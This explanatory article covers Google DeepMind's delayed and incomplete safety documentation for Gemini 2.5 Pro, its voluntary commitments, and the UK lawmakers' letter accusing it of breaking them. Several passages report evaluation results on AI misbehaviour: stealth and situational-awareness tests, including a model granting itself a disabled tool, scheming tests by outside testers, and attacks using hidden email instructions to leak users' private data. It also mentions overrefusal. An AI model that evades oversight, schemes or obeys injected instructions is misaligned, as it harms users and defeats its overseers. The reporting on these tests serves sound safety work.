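# How Google DeepMind responded to criticism of its AI safety documentation

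## What Google had promised to publish, and how to measure a response

Google DeepMind is a London-based artificial intelligence laboratory and a division of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. It develops Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot of the same name. The public promises that cover its work are in Google's name.

Like its main competitors, Google publishes safety documents about its models. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model yet, available to the public without one. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to governments. In August, 60 UK lawmakers made the same accusation in an open letter. Google denied breaking any promises, but it published more about some of its later models. Judging whether this counts as a change in practice requires knowing what Google had promised to publish and having a way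 to measure what it did after the complaints.

### The documents

The model card, which some companies call a system card, is the shortest of the documents. According to Google's *Model Cards* website, Google researchers explored the idea in a 2018 paper as a structured way to set out the essential facts about a machine learning model. Google's cards for Gemini are meant to cover a model's known limitations and safety performance, and Google's measures against risk, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (April 2025) and *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (July 2026).

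A technical report is much longer and covers the design, performance and safety of a whole model family. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) likens it to an academic paper. Google's stated practice in spring 2025 was to publish one per family, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said the next one would come after the 2.5 series became "generally available". Google can let anyone use a model labelled "experimental" or "preview" before declaring it generally available, so the public may be using a model well before its fullest safety document exists.

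The third type is the framework report, which gives one model's results under Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, covers each risk in turn, giving the threats Google considered, the tests it ran, the results and a verdict. Google DeepMind says on its website that these reports contain the full results and that the model cards summarise them.

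In the Gemini 2.0 Flash card of 15 April 2025, Google promised to publish extra reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". The matching paragraph of the Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview card, as updated on 9 May, still mentioned the technical report but not the regular reports.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind writes its framework reports under its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy it first published on 17 May 2024 and revised in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy.

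Google DeepMind's framework centers on critical capability levels, which are levels of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, Google DeepMind traces the main ways a model could lead to such harm and works out the minimum abilities the model would need. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has these levels for weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also has a lower tier of "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

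Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds a little below the critical levels, to leave time to prepare. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, its staff run "early warning evaluations". If the model crosses an alert threshold, it or a successor may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Staff then judge how close the model is to that level and draw up a response, which usually means adding safeguards. It can also mean moving the alert threshold, if they conclude that the critical level is still far off. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of cyber tests and none of 13 in a newer set. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had met the alert threshold for cyber attacks but had not reached the critical level.

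Google publishes framework reports, but the April 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Framework does not require it to. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities, and it "may also consider" telling other outside organisations. The framework does not commit the company to informing the public and sets no deadline. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* rates the update as an improvement overall, but one that still relies on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

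### Three sets of promises

Critics looked elsewhere for actual promises to publish. Two weeks after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nolan and Kahn (2025) set out three such promises in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

The oldest promise dates from July 2023, when Google and six other companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) sets out the commitments, the sixth of which is to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies may withhold results on dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible.

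Models are "within scope" of the commitments only if they are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples given are models of 2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, Gemini 2.5 Pro easily qualified. If the frontier moves with the industry, the model had to be more powerful than every rival on the day it came out, and Google was advertising at the time that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn thought it was almost certainly in scope, which seems right on either reading. The White House text sets no deadline for publishing a report.

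The second set is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which Google and other companies endorsed in October 2023. Its third action is public reporting, including "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases". The code uses "should" throughout and again sets no deadline.

The code does come with a monitoring tool, a voluntary questionnaire run by the OECD. Google (2025) filed its answers on 22 April 2025, four weeks after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asked how often it updates its documentation, Google replied that it publishes model cards and technical reports "regularly". Asked how the documentation reflects significant new releases, it described its annual report on responsible AI. An annual report is of little use to readers who want a model's safety test results on the day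 of its release.

The third set, which is central to the lawmakers' letter, is the Seoul commitments. Google and 15 other companies made them at the AI Seoul Summit, and the UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) online on 21 May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) confirms that the summit ran from 21 to 22 May. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, wrongly dates the summit to February 2024, although her earlier article with Kahn gives the month as May.

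Three of the eight numbered paragraphs bear on the dispute. The wording here follows the copy of the official text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

Under Paragraph I, the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage of development and use. They must do so "before deploying that model or system" and, where appropriate, both before training starts and while it is under way. The commitment on external testing is less firm than the one on pre-deployment assessment, since the companies "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", with independent evaluators and home governments among the examples. Nobody defined "deploying", which matters a good deal when a company calls its first public release an experiment.

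Paragraph VII commits the companies to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above (I-VI)", except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The companies should still share information too sensitive for the public with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". Google's home government is that of the United States, where the company has its headquarters, regardless of where Google DeepMind has its offices. The paragraph therefore gives the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, no clear claim to Google's confidential results. How much a company should disclose, and to whom, is an open question. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield,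 2025) examines it.

In paragraph VIII, the companies agreed to "explain how, if at all, external actors" such as governments, academics and civil society are involved in assessing the risks of their models. They also agreed to explain how outsiders are involved in judging whether the company's safety framework is adequate and whether the company keeps to it. "If at all" allows a company to answer that nobody outside was involved, but it is harder to read as permission to give no answer. Paragraph VII has an exception for commercial secrets, which paragraph VIII does not repeat. The companies did not expressly agree to name each tester or to give a separate explanation for each model.

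None of these paragraphs mentions a model card. The closest passage is in the Seoul text's preamble, where the companies affirm their commitment to current best practices, including to "publicly report" their models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. That commitment has no timetable either. The preamble also lets companies change their approach over time, provided they say so publicly and give reasons. Whether Google's conduct in 2025 breached any of these commitments depends largely on how one reads the qualifiers, and Google and the lawmakers read them differently.

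No court or regulator could enforce any of the three. The White House and Seoul texts both call their commitments "voluntary", and the G7 governments describe their code as "voluntary guidance". PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* pointed out in 2023 that the American commitments left open who would hold the companies to account. PauseAI, the campaign group that published the lawmakers' letter, concedes in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the Seoul promises were "not enforced in any jurisdiction". In July 2025 an MP asked what the UK government was doing to make signatories honour those promises. The minister, Clark (2025), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was in discussions with developers.

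The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments when they were signed, but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Some have since followed, including California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes in its comparison. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This makes Google's later actions harder to interpret, because a company may publish more to comply with a law rather than to respond to its critics.

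### Four measures and a scale

Responsiveness means how far a company's conduct changes after criticism. It is not the same as how good the conduct is. A developer with excellent documentation has little to change, and one with very poor documentation could respond strongly and still end up behind its rivals. Four measures capture the change:

1. The number of days between public access and the first safety document. The count starts on the day when any member of the public can use the model, whatever label the company gives the release. Starting at general availability would let the company set its own clock. A statement that a report is "forthcoming" does not stop the count.
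2. The detail of the results. A useful document gives the test, the score, the threshold and the company's conclusion for each severe risk. Page counts are a poor substitute, since a long report can be mostly benchmarks. Some gaps are legitimate: Google withheld details of its weapons threat models from the Deep Think card to prevent misuse, and both the White House and Seoul texts leave room for that.
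3. Whether the company names its outside testers and the dates of their tests. Names let a reader check with the tester. Dates show whether the testing came early enough to affect the release.
4. Whether a standing rule changed. One prompt and thorough report may reflect a quiet month or a cautious manager. A written commitment to publish by a fixed point, for every model, also covers the releases that nobody is watching. Google's starting position in spring 2025 was one technical report per family after general availability, and model cards "regularly".

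Three of these measures closely follow the demands in the lawmakers' letter. Nolan reported that the signatories wanted Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to commit to a set timeline for safety reports, and to name the governments and third parties involved in testing, with exact testing timelines. The measures therefore favour the critics' idea of improvement. If Google had responded by testing its models more thoroughly but published nothing about it, the measures would not show the change. But the complaint was about disclosure, which outsiders can observe.

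The results fit on a three-step scale. A highly responsive company concedes the fault and changes its rule. An intermediate one denies fault but changes some of its conduct. A company with low responsiveness neither answers its critics nor changes anything. The scale is specific to this reference, and regulators and researchers do not use it. It is also coarse. A company that denies fault and changes nothing falls between low and intermediate, and one that quietly adopts a publication deadline while denying fault falls between intermediate and high.

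## The release record: what Google published about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025. Its *Release notes*, a dated log of changes to the Gemini app, list the model that day as "2.5 Pro (experimental)", available to paying subscribers and some business and education customers. Developers also had access. On 28 March Google (2025) announced the model to users of Workspace, its office software. A day later it made the model free to all Gemini app users, with usage limits.

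Anyone who subscribed could use the model on 25 March, so that date is day 0. Counting from the free release would lower each figure below by four days.

| Date (2025) | Day | What Google published | Results for severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Launch announcement, no safety document | None |
| 16 April | 22 | First model card (cover and 7 pages) | None |
| 28 April | 34 | Expanded model card | First results under the Frontier Safety Framework |
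| 9 May | 45 | Revised model card (cover and 17 pages) | Results for the March version, partial retests of the May version |
| 17 June | 84 | Technical report | Updated results, plus a summary of external testing |

Critics complained that the first model card was late and contained little. Google added to it within weeks but could not undo the delay.

### Lateness and the "experimental" label

The AI policy newsletter Transformer objected within days, calling the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposedly better than those models. Transformer argued that without a model card, outsiders could not tell whether Google had checked for the same risk, and that they have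 no other way to find out while AI companies regulate themselves. Google DeepMind had not replied by the time the newsletter went out.

On 2 April a Google spokesperson gave the company's first explanation, telling Nolan and Kahn that the model had gone through "pre-release testing" and that a report and model cards were "forthcoming". On 3 April Google also told the news site TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was "experimental". Google had still not published a card by 9 April, day 15. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. Her comparison fits only if Google had put off the testing, which Google denied, though it had certainly put off publishing the results.

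The "experimental" argument has some merit. In the release notes, Google describes experimental models as early previews that "can have unexpected behaviors" and says it releases them to get user feedback. A model card soon goes out of date if the model changes within weeks, and Google did replace the March version on 6 May.

The "experimental" label did not limit who could use the model or make it less useful to someone who wanted to misuse it. Google wrote from its Gemini account on 29 March that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap", in a post that Android Authority (2025) reproduced. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March* lists the free release among the month's highlights. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google was also making the model widely available to American college students.

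Google labelled versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro inconsistently. It titled the April model card "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", although the benchmark scores came from the model it had released in March as experimental. In the May revision, Google DeepMind added a footnote renaming the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and kept "Preview" for the 6 May version. The release notes also label the 6 May version "experimental".

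Google published the first model card on 16 April, two months before Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available and while the app still offered it as experimental. This timing is the strongest evidence against the argument that the model's experimental status justified withholding a card in March, since the same reason would still have applied in April. Google evidently could document an experimental model, but had not done so in time for the release.

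It is harder to treat this as a single lapse because an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also has a model card dated months after its release. Google released 2.0 Flash to all users of the Gemini app as an experimental model on 11 December 2024, and made it the app's standard model, with no experimental label, on 30 January 2025. The model card is dated 15 April 2025, 125 days after the first release and 75 days after the second. The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated one day later. In February, between the second release and the date on the 2.0 Flash card, Google (2025) wrote in an update on its responsible AI work that it "regularly" published model cards and technical reports.

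On 17 April, the day after the first card for 2.5 Pro, Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash to users of the app, again as an experiment. That model had no report either, according to Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), and a spokesperson said one was "coming soon". Three models in about four months had now reached the public before their safety documents, which looks like a habit, although the Flash models are smaller and probably less dangerous than 2.5 Pro.

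When the first model card came out, a Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

### What the first card contained

The 16 April model card has a cover and seven numbered pages, though Kahn and Nolan counted six. A table comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with its rivals on twelve capability benchmarks fills one page. The safety section starts on page 5 and contains five numbers.

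All five come from automated tests, and each measures the change from an older Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For text, Google DeepMind reported that violations of its safety policies fell by 3.6 percentage points. It did not give the older model's rate, so readers cannot work out how often the new model violated the policies. A fall of 3.6 points would be a much greater improvement from 5% than from 40%.

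Three of the tests measure compliance with Google's content policies, which cover things like hate speech, harassment and sexually explicit material. The other two measure the tone of the model's refusals and how well it follows instructions while staying safe. None measures whether the model helps with weapons or cyber attacks, the risks this dispute is about. For its "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the development team run to inform release decisions, Google reported "low violation rates" but gave no figure. The main safety limitations it listed were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

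Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this "meager documentation for Google's top AI model". He objected in particular to the lack of results from red-teaming, which means trying to trick the model into dangerous output such as instructions for a biological weapon. Dataconomy reported that two other experts, Thomas Woodside and Peter Wildeford, who co-founded a policy institute, made similar complaints to TechCrunch. IAPS's *Google's latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say* confirms Wildeford's part in the story.

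Wildeford and Woodside also complained that the card left out the Frontier Safety Framework. This is not strictly true, because the card dated 16 April lists "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations" in a single bullet among the kinds of test Google had run. But the card gives no test, score or conclusion under the framework, so the complaint was right in substance. The card does not mention outside testers.

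### The fuller documents

Google published an expanded card on 28 April. Notes in the 9 May revision correct a chart and update some results in the section on the framework, so the April card already included that section. The figures below come from the 9 May revision and are for the version of the model that the public had been using since March.

Google DeepMind tested the model on weapons with multiple-choice questions and with open-ended questions, whose answers experts judged. The model gave more accurate and detailed answers than Gemini 2.0, "potentially lowering barriers" for people with few resources. It could not reliably help them through the hardest steps, so Google concluded that it was below the critical capability level. This answered the question that Transformer had asked in March.

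The tests for cyber attacks were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated server to find hidden information. On a new set built around the skills that real attacks require, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. The model crossed the alert threshold, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level for helping with high-impact attacks, which Google defines as cutting their cost by a factor of ten or more. Google DeepMind thought revisions "in the next few months" might reach that level, and it began testing more often and speeding up its safeguards.

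The most important omission from the first model card was that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already available to the public, had triggered one of Google's own early warnings. The public learned of this no earlier than day 34 after the release.

Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability to automate AI research with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks that each take a human several hours. It left out two tasks that needed internet access. The model averaged 0.73 on a scale where 0 is the poor solution it starts from and 1 is a good human solution. Google corrected this figure for the May revision, but the nearby text still describes the model's performance as "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance", which is hard to reconcile with 0.73 and appears to be left over from the earlier version.

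The last set of tests checked whether a model could deceive the people overseeing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 5 challenges in acting without detection and 2 of 11 in understanding and changing its own situation, for example by giving itself access to a tool that its settings had disabled.

For each severe risk, the May card generally gives the test, the score and the conclusion, but not the threshold. Google reported that the model had crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks but did not give the score that would trigger the alert, so readers cannot tell how far the model exceeded it.

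Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, the day the final version of the model was released. Google counts from general availability, so by its measure the report was on time, although it came 84 days after the public first had access to the model. About twenty of its pages concern safety, and they give some absolute rates rather than only differences between models. When Google used other AI models to attack Gemini 2.5 Pro with requests for dangerous content, 24.3% of cases resulted in violations, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

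Google tested whether an attacker could make the model send out a user's private information by hiding instructions in an email. One method succeeded in 63.8% of 500 test scenarios and another in 30.8%, though both had worked better against Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model also solved 6 of the 12 hard cyber attack challenges, up from 4, which Google called "surprisingly high aptitude". A challenge counted as solved if at least one of thirty or more attempts succeeded. Google still placed the model below the critical level.

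The five numbers from the first card did not hold up well. Google published new values for the same five measures in May and again in June:

| Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, in percentage points | 16 April card | 9 May card, same model | 17 June report, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, text | −3.6 | −7.0 | −0.9 |
| Policy violations, several languages | −2.1 | −2.1 | −3.5 |
| Policy violations, images | −4.2 | −0.8 | +1.8 |
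| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 | +18.4 |
| Following instructions | +12.6 | +4.3 | +14.8 |

In the first three rows, a minus sign means an improvement. Google explained both times that it had improved the tests, so the columns are not directly comparable. It added in June that it had trained the model to refuse less, and that staff who checked the flagged answers found nearly all of them to be false alarms or minor. These explanations are reasonable but incomplete. Google reported in April that violations involving images had fallen by 4.2 points, and in June that they had risen by 1.8. None of the three documents gives underlying rates for these tests, so nobody outside Google can tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the tests.

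Google was slower to report on outside testing than on its own. Its May card mentioned unnamed "third party external testers" for weapons risks but reported only internal results. This left a gap on chemical weapons, which Google's own open-ended questions did not cover. Google relied on the outside testers for that and did not publish a summary of their findings until June.

The June report has a section on testing by outside groups. Google paid the groups and let them choose their own methods and turn off the safety filters. One group looked at whether the model would secretly pursue goals of its own. It found the model about as capable of scheming as other models it had tested, but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Specialists in chemistry, biology and logistics played attackers planning a mission and found the model's instructions too general to carry out.

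Google described the testers as civil society and commercial organisations, and elsewhere in the report mentioned "a government body", but named none of them. Nolan and Kahn had asked in April whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and Google had not answered. The lawmakers later asked the same question in their letter.

### What Google had tested before the release

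Bankston offered two explanations for the thin first card. Either Google had not finished its safety testing when it released the model, and still had not finished by mid-April, or it had finished but now had a policy of withholding the results until full release. Google published framework results in the expanded card about seven weeks before general availability, which counts against the second explanation.

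The evidence on the first explanation is mixed. In the statement of 2 April, the spokesperson mentioned two kinds of testing before the release, "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". In Google's documents, these are separate from the framework's tests for severe risks. The spokesperson used the word "including", so there may have been other tests, but it is odd to leave out the most important ones when answering a complaint about safety.

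In the card of 16 April, Google wrote that it had run a range of evaluations "prior to release" and listed the framework evaluations among them. In the May revision, Google removed "prior to release" from that passage and moved the framework evaluations to their own section. There it based its confidence instead on the results for Gemini 2.0, which it said had already made it unlikely that the new model would reach a critical capability level.

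Alert thresholds leave a margin for models developed between rounds of tests, so Google could have released Gemini 2.5 Pro based on its predecessor's results and tested the new model later. The margin was wide enough, although 2.5 Pro's cyber attack capabilities took up part of it. By June, Google had also removed the sentence about Gemini 2.0. It now wrote that it had run its full set of tests because 2.5 Pro was so much better than 2.0 Pro, but it did not say when it ran them.

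These may be ordinary edits to tidy the document. But some of the published results probably date from after the release, because in May Google updated the March model's deception scores using new versions of the tests.

External testers had access for "a number of weeks" and mainly tested the version that Google released on 6 May, six weeks after the first public version. They did not test the final version. Google describes no external tests of the version it released in March, but it does not rule them out.

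Google may have run every framework test before 25 March and been slow to write up the results, or it may have run some of them in April, when anyone could already use the model. Its documents are consistent with both possibilities, because neither the cards nor the technical report gives the dates of the tests.

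## The accusation and the answer: the UK lawmakers' letter

PauseAI UK, the British arm of a group that wants a worldwide pause in the development of advanced AI, made Google's silence about who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro the main charge in a campaign. On 29 August 2025 it published an open letter in which 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". Google denied breaking its commitments. But its spokesperson also told a journalist, 157 days after the launch, who some of the outside testers were and that the British government's testers had received the model only after its release.

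### From a protest to a letter

PauseAI began by protesting outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. The group calls the protest its biggest yet in *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025). Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, recalls in *One Year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that until about that time the group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. Ella Hughes, who organised the June protest, said Google needed reminding that people were watching "even if the politicians are letting things slide", according to the Islington Tribune's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*.

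The group's volunteers then emailed their MPs and asked them to sign a letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025) confirms that the letter had 60 signatories when it came out. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) later listed 63.

Fourteen of those 63 are MPs and 22 are members of the House of Lords, including two bishops. The other 27 belong to the devolved legislatures, with ten each in Scotland and Northern Ireland and seven in Wales. The best-known signatories include Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. The signatories come from more than ten parties, but they include few of the 650 members of the House of Commons, the chamber that could most easily put pressure on ministers.

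The signatories made three demands, which PauseAI had already made in the same words at the June protest:

1. Google should define "deployment" so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
2. Google should publish a specific timeline for releasing safety evaluation reports on all future models.
3. For each release, Google should say which government agencies and independent third parties are testing the model, and exactly when.

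In a statement published with the letter, Kidron wrote that voluntary promises work only if they are transparent, and that people need to know the timeline and who the testers are to have faith in the process. Browne wrote that if companies like Google treat the commitments as optional, it could lead to a dangerous race to release ever more powerful AI without safeguards.

The three demands go further than the Seoul text, which does not expressly require any of them. PauseAI had told its supporters that it was only asking Google to honour promises it had already made, but the demands are better understood as a proposal for closing the gaps in the commitments. Those gaps also make it hard to prove that Google broke the commitments.

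The letter does not ask for a pause in AI development, so the lawmakers did not endorse PauseAI's larger goal by signing. It also understates how much Google had disclosed. It mentions the "minimal" first model card but not the June technical report, in which Google summarised its external testing without naming the testers.

### Google's denial

PauseAI UK showed the letter to TIME before publishing it. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told the magazine that the company was "fulfilling" its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. The spokesperson added that UK AISI and other outsiders were among those who ran "rigorous safety checks" on Google's models, including Gemini 2.5. Nolan received much the same statement on the day the letter came out, along with one that said Google stood by its testing and reporting.

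A reader could easily misread this to mean that UK AISI had checked the model before its public release. Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release on 25 March. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models scheme against their users or developers, so it was probably the unnamed group in the June report that had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro for scheming.

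This disclosure was substantive, since Google had not answered the same question about governments in April, but it was limited. Google gave the names to a magazine rather than putting them in a model card, where readers would look for them. It did not say how long after 25 March UK AISI received the model or what the institute found, and TIME reports no dates for the other three testers. Google had already written in June that its external testers worked mainly on the version released on 6 May, which makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that they did much testing before the first release.

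Testing after release still has some value. Google replaced the March version within six weeks, and outside findings could have shaped the replacement. But they could not have influenced the decision to give the public access to the March version, and informing such decisions is a large part of a government testing institute's purpose.

### Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

Google's statement did not explain how the company interpreted the commitments. PauseAI argues in the background paper accompanying the letter that Google violated the "spirit" of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, and "explicitly" violated paragraph VIII, on explaining the role of outsiders. The letter itself cites only paragraph VIII by number.

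Google's best defence is that the text sets no deadlines. Under a literal reading, any publication date would have been on time, including days 22, 34 and 84, when Google published its documents.

Under the literal reading, a company could publish its safety results ten years later, when nobody used the model any more, and still claim to have kept its word. Most people would take a promise to report on a model's risks to mean that the report will come while it is still useful. If Google had wanted a two-month grace period, it could have said so when it signed.

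The right deadline is less obvious. If every report had to come out on release day, safety staff might rush their tests or put off more important work. A deadline one month after release might well lead to better evaluations. Google's first model card would have met that deadline, but it contained almost nothing about severe risks. The first results under the Frontier Safety Framework would have missed it by a few days.

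One could also object that the letter's demands deal only with public releases. AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and some of the most serious risks may arise then. This is a fair criticism of the demands as safety policy, but it is a weak defense of Google, because the company had made promises about deployment and the lawmakers were entitled to hold it to them.

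#### Paragraph I: assessing the risks before deployment

PauseAI bases its charge under paragraph I on two facts: Google published its first safety report almost a month after the release, and the report did not mention external testing. Neither fact shows that Google failed to assess the risks, because a company can test a model thoroughly without telling anyone. The delay is at most a reason to suspect that some tests ran late.

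Under paragraph I of the Seoul text, companies should consider results from "internal and external evaluations as appropriate". PauseAI also replaced "internal and" with an ellipsis when it quoted this passage, which makes external testing seem more central to the commitment than it is.

Google's statement to TIME about UK AISI is stronger evidence of a breach than anything in the background paper, but it does not prove one. The words "should" and "as appropriate" leave a company a lot of discretion, and Google's home government is the US government, so the British institute had no special right to the model. But Google had described Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet, and if outside testing before release was not appropriate for that model, it is hard to think of one for which it would be.

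Whether outside testing came in time could depend on what "deploying" means. If Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, UK AISI tested it too late. But Google did not declare the model generally available until 17 June. If that counts as deployment, UK AISI may have tested the model beforehand, and Google could say that the outside results had come in time. This is why the lawmakers put the definition first among their demands.

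Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had defended the "experimental" label in April. In TIME's summary, she said that such releases were limited and that a model card would follow with the production version. That would be reasonable for a small trial, but TIME reported that hundreds of millions of free users had just received this model. The lawmakers argued, more convincingly, that a frontier system "has been deployed in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it.

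The letter does not address whether Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for severe risks before 25 March or relied at first on the results for Gemini 2.0. This may be the most serious question under paragraph I. Google had promised to assess a model's risks before deploying "that model", so it is debatable whether results for Gemini 2.0 would be enough. If Google did test 2.5 Pro in time, it could settle the question by publishing the test dates.

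#### Paragraph VIII: explaining the role of outsiders

In paragraph VIII, the companies commit to explaining "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing the risks of their models. PauseAI says Google broke this commitment by not stating whether governments had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when reporters asked directly.

In Google's defence, it had not promised to reply to journalists, and paragraph VIII has no deadline and does not clearly require a new explanation for every model. By June, Google had also explained part of the process in its technical report. PauseAI's paper is slightly unfair in claiming that none of Google's reports stated whether governments had been involved, because the June report refers to "a government body" without naming it.

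Even so, PauseAI has a stronger case here than under paragraph I. Governments are the first example of outsiders in the text, so a company should at least say whether any government took part. If UK AISI did not yet have the model in April and no other government had tested it, Google would have had to answer no at that point, which would have been embarrassing but would have kept the promise.

Confidentiality is not a convincing excuse either. Google told TIME in August that UK AISI had tested the model, and disclosing this seems to have done no harm. Google could presumably have said in the first model card that government testing had not started or was under way.

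Google explained the role of outsiders slowly and in pieces. It published nothing about them for the first 34 days, then mentioned unnamed testers, summarised their work in June and named some of them in August. If paragraph VIII is to have any practical force, Google was not complying with it in the spring of 2025. By the time Google said it was "fulfilling" its commitments, it had corrected much of the failure, partly in the same exchange with TIME.

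In an online discussion that week, one commenter concerned about AI risk objected to the letter, arguing that the promise to report had no deadline and that Google might not have broken any commitment. After others pointed to the background paper and to UK AISI's late access, the commenter agreed that Google had not, on balance, fully complied, but did not much care about these particular commitments.

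### Why the lawmakers singled out Google

Other companies also released models without prompt safety reports. When the letter came out, Elon Musk's xAI had still not published one for Grok 4, which it had released in July. TIME also points out that OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same time Google took to publish its first model card.

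Nolan gives two more examples. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first card and drew similar criticism. OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that it was "not a frontier model" and that other OpenAI models beat it on many benchmarks.

Miller told TIME that PauseAI was concerned about other companies too and had focused on Google because of its proximity. Google DeepMind is based in London, so British politicians have a better chance of influencing it than a company based in California. This explanation doesn't imply that Google behaved worse than the other companies.

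The objection is that this approach lets the worst performers escape scrutiny. Google arguably ranked no lower than third among the leading developers in publishing test results, well ahead of Meta and xAI. If campaigners criticise a company that publishes late and ignore one that publishes nothing, they risk teaching companies that disclosing some results brings more trouble than publishing nothing.

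There are still reasons to single out Google. Meta and xAI already had a poor reputation for safety, so the public would have learned little from another complaint about them. Google's reputation was fairly good, and few people knew how it had handled Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its models were also among the most capable in the world, which makes a gap in its testing more worrying than the same gap at a developer with less capable models.

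Google's 22-day delay looked less like the habit of an unusually careless company because OpenAI had let the same number of days pass a few weeks earlier. The comparison does not, however, affect whether Google kept its own promises.

### The response from Google and from Parliament

The signatories ended the letter by saying they awaited a response and "concrete actions". Google and Hassabis seem not to have replied publicly, though Google may have written to the signatories privately. When Miller reviewed the campaign in June 2026, he described what TIME had uncovered about UK AISI and what Google did with its next major model, but he did not mention a reply. In the statements that TIME and Nolan reported, the company did not accept or reject any of the three demands.

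British ministers had already avoided passing judgment. On 24 June 2025, two months before the letter, an MP asked whether the technology secretary would discuss the Seoul commitments with Google. On 2 July, an MP asked more pointedly what assessment the minister had made of Google's compliance in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both questions appear in *Google* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

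Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, gave the same answer to both. She repeated the government's general position on the Seoul signatories. She then welcomed Google's recent framework, which addresses deception by AI models, and Google's plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. She did not say whether Google had complied.

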